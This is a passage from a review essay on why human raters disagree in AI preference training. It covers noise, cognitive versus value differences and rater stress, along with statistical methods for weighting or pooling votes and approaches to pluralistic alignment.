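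A lasting belief of this kind would count as a cognitive difference, since a rater who learned how often the car really crashes would probably vote differently. But the experiment created the beliefs, so it shows that beliefs can alter preferences but doesn't measure how much raters' own beliefs vary. Chatbot raters could differ in a similar way, though this is an inference from driving to text. For example, someone who thinks models often invent facts might prefer the more hedged of two answers.

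Raters' mistaken beliefs could also harm training. In a simulation with artificial raters, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid with dangerous squares. The agent's average score was 7.9 when the raters correctly believed that it made no random moves, but 3.5 when they believed that it moved at random half the time.

### Six people and a changing set of labels

Developers can also change the task itself. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) asked six people to label social media posts for hostility towards autistic people, and revised the labels after each round in response to the raters' comments.

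In the first round, raters labeled posts as explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist or not ableist (ableism is prejudice against disabled people). Agreement was −0.3, which is worse than chance. It rose to 0.2 in the second round, when the researchers added a label for unrelated posts. In the third, they separated anti-autistic posts from other ableist ones, which made little difference. In the fourth, raters chose only between anti-autistic, not anti-autistic and unrelated, and agreement became moderate. The researchers converted every round's labels to a yes-or-no scale before comparing them, so having fewer labels doesn't necessarily explain the improvement.

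The group's discussions showed that its members interpreted posts differently. Some looked for slurs, some considered the harm a post might do, and some tried to work out whether the writer was autistic. They also disagreed about whether a slur for disabled people was "ableist" or "anti-autistic".

When disagreement falls after clarification, differing interpretations were probably part of the problem. A shared definition will bring together the labels of two people who object to the same posts but use "ableist" differently. It gives people who object to different posts no reason to change their minds, but it may still change their labels, because people can follow a rule they disagree with. The guidelines in this study counted describing autism as a disease as ableist, and someone who saw nothing wrong with that description could still apply the label.

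Group pressure could have the same effect. The six people discussed their disagreements after every round. In the third round, half of them labelled certain posts as ableist but not anti-autistic when working alone. When they worked together, they labelled the same posts only as explicitly anti-autistic and felt less confident about calling any post "not ableist". After one discussion, a person changed the label on a passage about "atypical" responses in autistic children from implicitly to explicitly ableist. The researchers attribute this to a better understanding of how such words treat autistic people as abnormal, but the person could also have been deferring to the group.

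Each round used new posts so that people couldn't repeat remembered answers, but some rounds may have been easier as a result. There was no second group that used the new labels without discussions, so we can't separate the effects of clearer labels, practice, pressure and easier posts.

People readily adopt labels they know are approved. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, 12 trainees' agreement with reference labels rose from 65% to 92% after they saw those labels and revised their own. The paper warns against treating the 92% as independent agreement.

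Written guidelines avoid some of the pressure of a live discussion. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked people to mark a range of acceptable ratings for each item instead of a single point. A wide range shows that a person finds the item ambiguous, while ranges that don't overlap show that people disagree. Small groups discussed disputed items and wrote guidelines, which Chen and Zhang added to the instructions. The guidelines reduced disagreement on the 10% of items with the most disagreement, by 22% when people judged how similar two words are and by 11% when they judged how toxic a comment is.

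Each task had only 50 items, so these figures come from five items per task. The researchers chose the items with the most extreme scores, and such scores tend to be less extreme when measured again, even if nothing has changed.

Chen and Zhang also tried giving raters more context, such as the comment a post replied to. This made raters more certain about the most ambiguous items, but disagreement across all items rose by 2% on one task and 4% on the other. If this small rise is real, resolving an ambiguity may sometimes reveal that raters hold different values.

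### Stress as a passing state

Working conditions might also shift raters' judgments without anyone intending it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that raters under sustained stress come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation over replies that move on to advice. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who review violent and abusive material, and the paper reports no measurements from people comparing AI answers.

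A state is a temporary condition, such as being tired or upset, while a trait lasts. A rater with a lasting taste for reassurance would favour comforting replies before, during and after a distressing assignment, while a rater who favoured them because of stress would do so only until the stress passed.

A rater's bad afternoon adds to occasion noise, and its effects mostly average out over many raters. Stress that lasts for weeks is harder to detect, because it could affect both a test and a retest two weeks later and so look like a trait. If everyone on a project is under the same stress, their votes may shift in the same direction, so agreement between raters won't reveal the problem either.

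Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show why more votes wouldn't remove such a shift. If stressed raters cast a fraction f of the votes, and stress raises their chance of picking the comforting reply by δ, that reply's share of the votes rises by f × δ. For illustration, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even vote becomes 53–47 and the fitted score gap becomes 0.12.

The hypothesis most directly predicts that raters' preference for comforting replies grows as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires company records of what each rater saw and when. Votes that stayed steady over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

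Outsiders can only look for traces of rater stress in finished models. These traces should be strongest in replies to people in distress and weakest in replies to factual questions. The researchers plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3. It would test whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether stressed raters caused that language. To test the cause, they suggest experiments that compare ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions. These experiments would need ethical review. Using the same raters in both conditions would separate the effects of temporary stress from those of lasting traits.

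### Showing raters what others noticed

The most direct experiment would apply the working test to the same raters and items before and after each rater sees what the others noticed or meant. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) came close to this, using judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

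One text said that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The question was whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One person had said the text contradicts this because it gives a price of 5 or 6 cents. Two others had said the text leaves the question open because it gives only the lowest price. In the second round, the first person accepted the others' explanations and rejected their own. A cognitive difference should resolve this way when someone points out a missed detail.

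Overall, people rejected 11% of their own explanations. Removing the labels they no longer supported raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three people accepted. But that filter removes minority views, so it would raise agreement even if nobody had changed their mind.

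The 23% isn't a reliable estimate of the cognitive share. No comparison group reviewed only its own explanations, so some people may have corrected slips they would have caught anyway. In the two-week retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed 27% of their entailment labels without seeing any new information. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, uses the second round to assess consistency within and between people. The 23% could also be too low, because it includes the labels people withdrew but not the new ones they came to accept.

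A version for AI answers could solve these problems. Raters would compare pairs of answers, mark the passages that influenced them and write down what they took "helpful" to mean. A few weeks later, they would judge the same pairs again in private. Before judging a random half of the pairs they had disagreed on, each rater would see the other rater's marked passages and definition, but not their vote, to limit pressure to conform. For the other half, each would see only their own notes.

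Suppose each half starts with 100 disagreements. If 80 remain after raters review their own notes, and 50 remain after they see each other's, then noise and second thoughts account for about 20 and the exchange of notes for about 30 more. The remaining 50 would include value differences and any cognitive differences that the notes failed to convey. The researchers would also need to count changed votes, because two raters who persuaded each other would swap sides and still disagree. Reliably detecting a smaller effect, such as 80% of disagreements remaining in one half and 70% in the other, would require about 300 disagreements in each half, and more if each rater contributed several.

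The notes would miss influences that raters aren't aware of, and the swapped-choice experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made. Reading records could fill part of this gap by showing which lines one rater read and the other skipped. In the headache example, the experimenter could show only the line about a stiff neck to the rater who chose the short answer, and see whether she changes her vote. Other raters who had skipped that line would instead see a harmless line from the same answer, to check how many people switch just because someone pointed out a line.

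## What the evidence implies for pooling feedback

Suppose a developer learns that a rater picked the short headache answer because she skipped the line about a stiff neck. The developer could correct her vote, give it less weight, or count it like any other. The right choice depends on why the developer wanted her vote.

### What raters are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play: extension, evidence and authority.

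In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. A good rater votes as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any vote they disagree with. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

In the evidence role, a vote gives the designers a reason to believe something about either a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this role because the company let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement.

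In the authority role, raters have a right to a say because of who they are, whether or not they know more than the designers. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has to accept their decisions as binding. Paid crowd workers are rarely such a sample, and developers seldom explicitly agree to be bound by their decisions.

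Developers should treat the rater who skipped the warning differently depending on her role. If she is standing in for the designers, her vote is wrong only if they would have voted differently. If she is giving evidence about which answer is medically safer, missing the warning is an error to correct. If she has authority, her vote stands, since people who skim will use the system too. The developer can still show her the warning before she votes, much as legislators are briefed, and then count whatever she decides.

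Even when votes are treated as evidence, a cognitive difference isn't always an error. A rater who scans every medical text for danger signs reads in an unusual way, but his votes are better evidence about safety. If the developer wants to know which answer users will like at first glance, a skimming rater's vote is good evidence, provided many users skim.

Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". A developer can't remove raters who disagree with the designers and then claim that the rest represent the public. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

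Unclear roles can also cause disagreement. OpenAI instructed raters to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without specifying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the task. Designers could settle questions of style themselves, ask knowledgeable raters about factual accuracy, survey a community about offensiveness, and give a representative group the final say on how a model handles political controversies. For the headache answers, a developer could ask "Which answer is medically safer?" and, separately, "Which would you rather receive?" This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much safety should count against readability. If the developer asks only which answer is better, each rater makes that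 decision privately.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a different treatment for each kind of response they identify. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences on the spot, repair faulty instruments, and train on genuine preferences. The table applies the same approach to the sources of disagreement and divides cognitive differences by where they arise.

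| Source of disagreement | Sign | Suitable handling | Cost of misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Votes change on a retest, with no new information | Collect more votes and give erratic raters less weight | If taken for a value difference, the developer models opinions that nobody holds |
| No preference | Raters use a "no preference" button when they have one | Record a tie or leave the pair out | Forced guesses look like a divided public |
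| Unclear task | Votes converge once the instructions say who is asking | Rewrite the instructions and ask again | If taken for noise, the developer pays for more votes on an ambiguous question |
| Cognitive difference in what a word means | Votes stay the same on a retest but change when the question uses plainer words | Define the word or replace it | If taken for a value difference, the developer separates people who want the same thing |
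| Cognitive difference in what raters notice | Votes stay the same on a retest but change when raters see what others noticed | Point out the content and ask again, or weight factual judgments by error rates | If taken for a value difference, an oversight keeps its influence on the model |
| Cognitive difference in reasoning | Votes stay the same on a retest but change when raters see each other's arguments | Show the arguments before the vote, or ask about each step | If taken for carelessness, the developer may lose the raters who reason best |
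| Value difference | Votes stay the same through all these tests | Keep the split on record and choose a fair voting rule | If taken for an error, a minority loses its say |

The order of the tests matters because a rater who changes her vote after seeing a missed line might have changed it anyway, as people often do on a retest. A developer also doesn't need to test every pair. A few hundred disputed pairs would show which causes of disagreement are common, and the developer could then choose a remedy for the whole dataset.

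### Learning each rater's error rates

When a question has a correct answer, a developer can weight raters by the kinds of errors they make. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, describes each rater with a set of error rates called a confusion matrix. If raters only accept or reject answers, the matrix depends only on how often the rater rejects flawed answers and how often the rater rejects sound ones.

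Nobody knows these rates at the start, so the algorithm estimates them together with the correct answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas, which amount to the following steps:

1. Guess which answers are flawed, for example by majority vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the chance that each answer is flawed.
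4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose ten raters check an answer for factual errors. Four are careful and reject flawed answers 90% of the time, while the other six reject them only 30% of the time. All ten reject sound answers 10% of the time. Three of the careful raters and one of the others reject this answer, so it passes by six votes to four.

Each vote multiplies the odds that the answer is flawed by the chance of that vote if the answer is flawed, divided by the chance of the same vote if it is sound.

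| Votes | Chance of each vote if flawed | Chance of each vote if sound | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three careful raters reject | 90% | 10% | × 9 × 9 × 9 = × 729 |
| One careful rater accepts | 10% | 90% | ÷ 9 |
| One other rater rejects | 30% | 10% | × 3 |
| Five other raters accept | 70% | 90% | × (7/9)⁵ = × 0.28 |

If the odds start even, they become about 69 to 1 that the answer is flawed, or a 99% chance. The five acceptances are weak evidence that the answer is sound, because those raters also accept most flawed answers.

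A single accuracy score per rater would lose some of this information. With equal numbers of flawed and sound answers, the careful raters are right 90% of the time and the others 60%. Weighting the votes by those figures gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. This weighting undervalues the one rejection from the less careful group, whose members rarely reject a sound answer.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared these approaches using simulated raters, with three, five or seven votes per item. The Dawid–Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as in the example. When no raters were deliberately misleading, the advantage was only about three points.

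The 99% figure assumes even starting odds and raters who make their mistakes independently. If only 1% of answers were flawed, the same votes would put the chance at 41%. The raters' mistakes might not be independent either, since careful raters who learned from the same faulty textbook might all reject the same sound answer. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes an AI system for examining tissue slides, deals with a similar problem by counting all of one AI observer's votes on a slide as a single observation. Counting the ten raters' votes this way would reduce the odds to about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. With even starting odds, the true figure for real raters probably lies between 60% and 99%.

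Estimating the error rates also requires information beyond the votes. If half of all answers are flawed, any two of the careful raters will both reject the same answer 41% of the time, compared with 25% if their votes were unrelated. The algorithm can use such patterns to sort the answers into two groups, but as *BayesPath* points out, votes alone can't determine which group is the flawed one. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of videos with sound, addresses this by using each rater's record on a set of trusted labels as the starting estimate of their error rates. A developer could do the same by including answers with known errors among those being rated.

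The method suits a question like "Does this answer contain an error?" better than "How good is this answer?" With a five-point scale, it requires 20 error rates per rater. *AGORA* (2026), a study of combining AI judges, notes that sorting answers into fixed classes is the wrong model when quality varies continuously.

### Why error rates don't apply to taste

Now suppose the same ten raters judge tone. Four dislike jokes and each reject 90% of the answers that contain one, while the other six each reject 30%. Each of the ten rejects 10% of the answers without jokes. If the votes on an answer are the same as before, the calculation again gives 99%.

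That figure is now the chance that the answer contains a joke. The votes don't establish that a joke is a flaw, so the factor of 729 measures how well three rejections detect jokes, not how much those three opinions should count. If the developer used the factor as a weight, four people who dislike jokes would overrule six who mostly don't mind them. The software could not detect this problem, because the careful readers and the people who dislike jokes produce the same pattern of votes. Only outside evidence, such as the planted errors, can distinguish them.

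If 40% of raters object, a developer who wants to know what a community thinks should record that figure. Coyne argues that a yes-or-no result is usually enough for questions of fact, but that for community standards developers should measure how opinion splits. If the raters have authority, equal votes are the natural starting point. Any reasons to depart from equality, such as protecting a minority that would otherwise lose every time, would be reasons of fairness.

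Reward models have handled disagreement among raters badly. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested one on 150 pairs of answers. Its predictions correlated with people's estimated preferences at 0.80 when the request had a single correct answer, and at 0.57 when several answers could be right. The team retrained the model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when raters were likely to agree. They estimated agreement by having a language model vote ten times on each pair. A 10–0 vote added a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote 0.4, and a 5–5 vote nothing. The correlation for requests where several answers could be right rose to 0.63.

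The human estimates came from three people who guessed how ten others would vote, a task people tend to do poorly, as the experiments on word meanings found. The method also treats every split alike. If 60 of 100 raters miss an error, the model will still favour the wrong answer, though less strongly because the margin is small.

### Sharpness, profiles and types

Other methods keep the Bradley–Terry model but let it vary from rater to rater. The simplest gives each rater their own β, the reliability number that multiplies the gap between scores.

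As before, fitting alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds the scores fixed and assigns a high β to raters whose votes usually follow the score gaps. It then holds the β values fixed and adjusts the scores, giving more weight to votes from raters with a high β. The developer also has to set the average β, because the votes determine only the product of β and the gap.

GLAD, another model described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, applies a similar idea to questions with correct answers. It multiplies each rater's ability by each item's easiness. A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 60% on one with an easiness of 0.2. This keeps raters from looking unreliable just because they received harder items.

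Both models describe each rater with one number, which makes errors equally likely on sound and flawed answers. They therefore cannot represent the less careful raters in the worked example, who judge 90% of sound answers correctly and 30% of flawed ones.

Rater embeddings are more flexible. An embedding is a short list of numbers that the algorithm learns from a person's votes, and the predicted score of an answer depends on that list as well as on the text. In a simplified version:

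score for this rater = shared score + a × length + b × informality

A rater who avoids long answers gets a negative a. In practice the learned numbers rarely correspond to anything as clear as length.

A mixture model instead assumes a few types of rater, each with its own scores, and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. This needs fewer votes per person, but it describes unusual raters poorly.

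With either method, the developer can choose whose judgments to pool. Coyne describes jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that predicts how each rater in a dataset would label an item. The developer then decides which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions. If the pool has too few careful readers, a developer could give them half the seats for medical questions, but would need something other than the votes to identify them.

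### What a developer gains by knowing raters' types

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) worked out how much it helps to know which rater cast each vote. They assume that raters belong to types, each with its own scores, and that each type follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

They first show that the only sound way to combine the types' scores is a weighted sum, such as an average. We can learn the gaps between scores from comparisons, but not the zero point, which other rules depend on. For example, suppose one type gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, while another gives A 0 and B 1. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would choose B, because A's lowest score is 0 and B's is 1. Adding 10 to both of the second type's scores changes none of the predicted votes, but A's lowest score is now 3 and B's is still 1, so the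 rule chooses A. The sum favours A in both cases.

This average can't be estimated reliably from anonymous votes, but it helps to know which two votes came from the same person. Suppose answers A and B each get half the votes. If every rater picks A half the time, a rater who votes twice will pick A both times 25% of the time. If half of the raters pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, the chance is 41%. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of votes by the same person on different questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. They use the model to estimate how much the types differ on each pair of answers, and then partly correct direct preference optimisation for the difference.

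The data would be much better if they included a vote from every type on every pair. The unanimous votes would then be enough to recover the average gap. Suppose one type has a gap of 2 in favour of A and another has a gap of 1 in favour of B, so the average is 0.5 in favour of A. Both types pick A 23.7% of the time, and both pick B 8.7% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 2.72, is 1, which is the sum of the two gaps (2 − 1), and half of that is the average. Pooling all the votes would give a gap of only 0.30.

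The drawback is that about two-thirds of the votes in this example go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, a method that trains the AI model directly on the votes can be certain to reach the right answer with enough data only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. To use all the data, a developer would have to fit a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

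A test of the unanimous-vote method used Anthropic's public preference data and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. With the method, a reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. For direct preference optimisation, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

These results treat each type's scores as legitimate interests. In the earlier case where 60 of 100 raters miss an error, the two types are raters who miss errors and raters who notice them. If the two types' preferences are equally strong, even a perfectly estimated average favours the answer with the error. Knowing the types lets the developer add up the preferences correctly, but the 60 raters still don't know about the error.

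### Asking an AI judge which votes are biased

A developer can also adjust β for each vote instead of each rater. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate the probability D that a vote reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how suddenly it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a vote with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a vote with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

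One example is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second description, although it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge considers the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who answers correctly keeps full influence.

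The researchers tested the method on two collections of questions designed to trigger such biases, using simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger collection, a model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. A model trained with the adjusted β was right 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. The smaller collection showed a similar pattern, but its test set had only 21 questions.

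Lowering β for every vote equally couldn't have done this, since biased votes would still outnumber unbiased ones by three to one. The correct answer wins only if its votes get more than three times the weight of the others. The outcome therefore depends on how well the AI judge detects each bias. The gain over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, and at most one point for the four where it did little better than guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong. Their main comparisons don't include a model trained on the judge's choices alone, so it isn't clear how much the human votes contributed.

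Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system risks paternalism when it decides what people really prefer. Their defence is that they reinterpret votes only where long-established experiments show that people choose less rationally. This is reasonable for probability puzzles but weaker for the headache answers. A judge might attribute a vote for the long answer to an exaggerated fear of rare diseases, when the rater has decided that missing a rare emergency would be worse than causing needless worry. Even in the Linda problem, someone who takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist" has understood the question differently and made no logical mistake.

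### Weighting labels by psychological test scores

The most direct way to use raters' traits is to measure them and turn the scores into weights. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) used labels weighted this way to study how AI models rewrite autistic people's posts. Nine trained raters had labelled Reddit sentences as hostile or not hostile towards autistic people. They had also completed questionnaires on autistic traits and on attitudes to autism, and a test of implicit bias.

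The researchers rescaled each score so that the lowest rater in the pool got 0 and the highest got 1, and reversed the scores on the bias test so that a higher number always meant more trust. They averaged each rater's three numbers to get a trust score, then divided that by the team's average to get the rater's weight.

For example, three raters with trust scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would get weights of 1.6, 1 and 0.4. If only the first rater calls a sentence hostile, the weighted share of votes for "hostile" is 1.6 out of 3, or 53%, so that rater would outvote the other two if the cut-off were one half.

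Rizvi and colleagues argue that majority votes underrepresent people who are close to the community. Autistic raters may well have relevant knowledge. Those in the study recognised that "autism speak" in one post referred to the organisation Autism Speaks, while an AI model interpreted it as a way of talking. This supports giving insiders more weight when ratings are used as evidence. But the trait questionnaire doesn't test such knowledge, and the attitude scores come close to measuring values. Weighting by those scores gives people with less accepting attitudes less influence over what counts as hostile, which may be justified, but only on moral or political grounds. There is also no independent check on whether the weights improve accuracy, because the weighted labels serve as the correct answers.

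The scaling also has a practical weakness, because in a pool of nine, a rater's weight depends on who else is in the pool, and anyone with the lowest trust on all three measures gets no vote. People with the relevant experience don't always agree, either. Two autistic adults labelled the same 100 randomly chosen sentences and disagreed on 52.

*Beyond Keywords* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, sorted sentences into separate test sets by whether the raters who agreed on them scored high or low for autistic traits or bias. Keeping the groups' judgments separate lets readers see where they differ before anyone decides how to weigh them.

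### Screening raters for agreement

Developers influence the pool of feedback by choosing the raters. According to Coyne, OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting raters for InstructGPT. That makes sense if raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, but for other purposes it may exclude people who think differently along with those who are careless.

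Screening applicants by how often they agree with the researchers can exclude most of those who read differently, even if their agreement is only modestly lower. Suppose 70% of applicants read for the gist, as the researchers do, and agree with them on 80% of items on average. The other 30% scan for danger signs and agree on 65%. On a 40-item screening test with a pass mark of 75%, about 84% of the gist readers would pass, but only 12% of the scanners. Scanners would make up 30% of applicants but only about 6% of the raters hired. Agreement within the pool would rise, and the developer might take this as proof that the screening had worked.

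*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts a cautionary case in which UCLA researchers classified television programmes by violence. They worked so hard to get raters to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters applied the rules consistently, but few viewers would group the two programmes together.

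The paper recommends judging disagreement by the kind of task. If people are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and a rule strict enough to make them agree may no longer describe what people mean by "sexist."

Better screening would test for specific faults, using repeated items to find raters who contradict themselves and planted errors to find those who miss mistakes. A rater who misses 70% of planted errors shouldn't judge medical accuracy, but can still say which answer they would rather receive. Even these tests need some care, because raters who contradict themselves on close calls may be consistent when the difference between two answers is large.

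### Would a better noise model be enough?

A sceptic might say that developers don't need to know why raters disagree, because a flexible enough statistical model, with a different reliability for each rater, topic and vote, should learn which votes to trust.

For factual questions with a good anchor, this is largely right. In the worked example, the developer can find the probable flaw from the error rates of the six less careful raters, without knowing whether they skim, lack medical knowledge or work too fast.

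Without an anchor, a flexible model needs some other assumption about which votes are reliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own weight, w, between 0 and 1. If p is the chance that the true preference matches the recorded vote, then

P(recorded vote) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

The model counts a vote with a weight of 1 as given, ignores one with a weight of 0.5, and reverses one with a weight of 0. With a separate weight for every vote, it could fit any data. It can still learn from the votes because it assumes most of them are reliable and reduces the weight only of the minority that don't fit.

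That assumption works well when errors are occasional slips. But when most raters miss the same kind of error, the method would discount or even reverse the careful minority's votes. Weighting whole raters can also discount those votes. Adding parameters wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that choices alone can't separate preferences from errors applies to flexible noise models as much as simple ones.

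A noise model also changes only how much each vote counts when raters compare existing answers. But suppose the developer learns that most raters skip the end of long medical answers. Users probably do too, so the developer could train the AI to put the emergency warning in the first line. Raters who read for the gist and raters who scan for danger signs might both prefer that answer to either original.

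## What the evidence implies for pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems that represent or adapt to differing human views instead of one average view. Moving the emergency warning to the top of the headache answer may satisfy raters who want the same thing, but no change of layout can resolve a difference in what people want. Developers who attempt pluralistic alignment have to decide which differences count as views, or they may preserve a misreading as an opinion.

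### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a viewpoint that someone has specified, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as steering towards the values of one user.
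- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of a country's adults would say yes to a survey question, the model says yes 70% of the time.

These definitions apply to people's answers regardless of what produced them. If a cognitive difference produced the answers, a developer can represent the difference by including the answer it leads to, accommodate it by presenting the same content in another form, or correct it.

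### The range of reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree. To find the range of reasonable answers, they suggest surveying people, grouping similar replies, and polling to see which kinds of reply have enough support.

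A poll can record a shared oversight as a preference. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters preferred an answer because they had missed its factual error, so that answer would pass any threshold up to 60%. The developer should check the facts or show people the error before the poll. Otherwise the model would present a mistake as one of several legitimate opinions, which is a form of the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues warn about.

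When people understand a question differently, both answers may belong in the reply. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone who answers 1957 and someone who answers 1963 may know the same history. A good reply gives both years and explains what happened in each.

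Chua and colleagues tested how many answers people accept when they don't have to pick one. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as language, religion and work. Three people saw each prompt and could mark any number of its three answers as acceptable. They accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, and for 79% of prompts a majority accepted at least two, which a forced choice would have hidden.

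Chua and colleagues argue that the answers a single-winner rule discards can reflect coherent cultural or practical ways of seeing the issue, and quote participants' reasons in support. The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more answers with majority support adds little to that argument. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, the share would still have been about 80%. The finding shows that people were fairly easy to satisfy, whatever their reasons for accepting an answer.

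They also draw too sharp a contrast with preference training. A reward model scores an answer that nearly ties with the winner almost as highly. Most of the narrowing happens later, when training pushes the AI model towards high-scoring answers. Developers can counter it by directly rewarding a range of perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a set of models for different communities and another model to summarise their answers.

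### Imitating a mind or serving it

Steering towards a viewpoint means giving the answer that follows from it, so someone who asks what a utilitarian would say wants a utilitarian answer. Adapting to cognitive differences is another matter, because imitating how a person thinks is different from helping that person. For the rater who reads for the gist, a helpful reply would put the warning about a stiff neck first, while one that imitated her would leave it out.

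An assistant should usually accommodate cognitive differences by changing how it presents a reply: the order, the length, the number of options, or whether it uses text or speech. The facts and the stated level of confidence should stay the same for everyone. Imitating a way of thinking makes sense when the user asks for it, as a novelist might for a character who jumps to conclusions.

Whether a model should match a population also depends on its purpose. A hospital might test a leaflet on simulated patients. If 30% of real patients would overlook a warning, about 30% of the simulated ones should too, since the hospital wants to find such failures. But an AI medical assistant that left the warning out of 30% of its replies would be dangerous. Sorensen and colleagues raise a similar problem with harmful opinions, which a model matched to a population would repeat in proportion to their popularity.

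A developer who wants to represent people's views also has to separate those views from guesses. In the earlier case where 20 of 100 raters prefer A and the other 80 guess, a model that matched the 60–40 vote would choose B 40% of the time, although nobody prefers B.

Standard training may make models less pluralistic in any case. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that it makes them match populations less well. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* finds the same for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. It also finds that tuned models are harder to steer towards subjective judgments. It proposes an alternative, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on more than 40 datasets to infer from context what kind of answers to produce.

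### Whose ratings, and how developers combine them

Developers can also test how training on different people's ratings changes a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). Each person rated five AI replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness and two other qualities. The replies came from a model without safety filtering.

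Ali and colleagues found that men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and that conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. They then trained separate models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored just under 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings.

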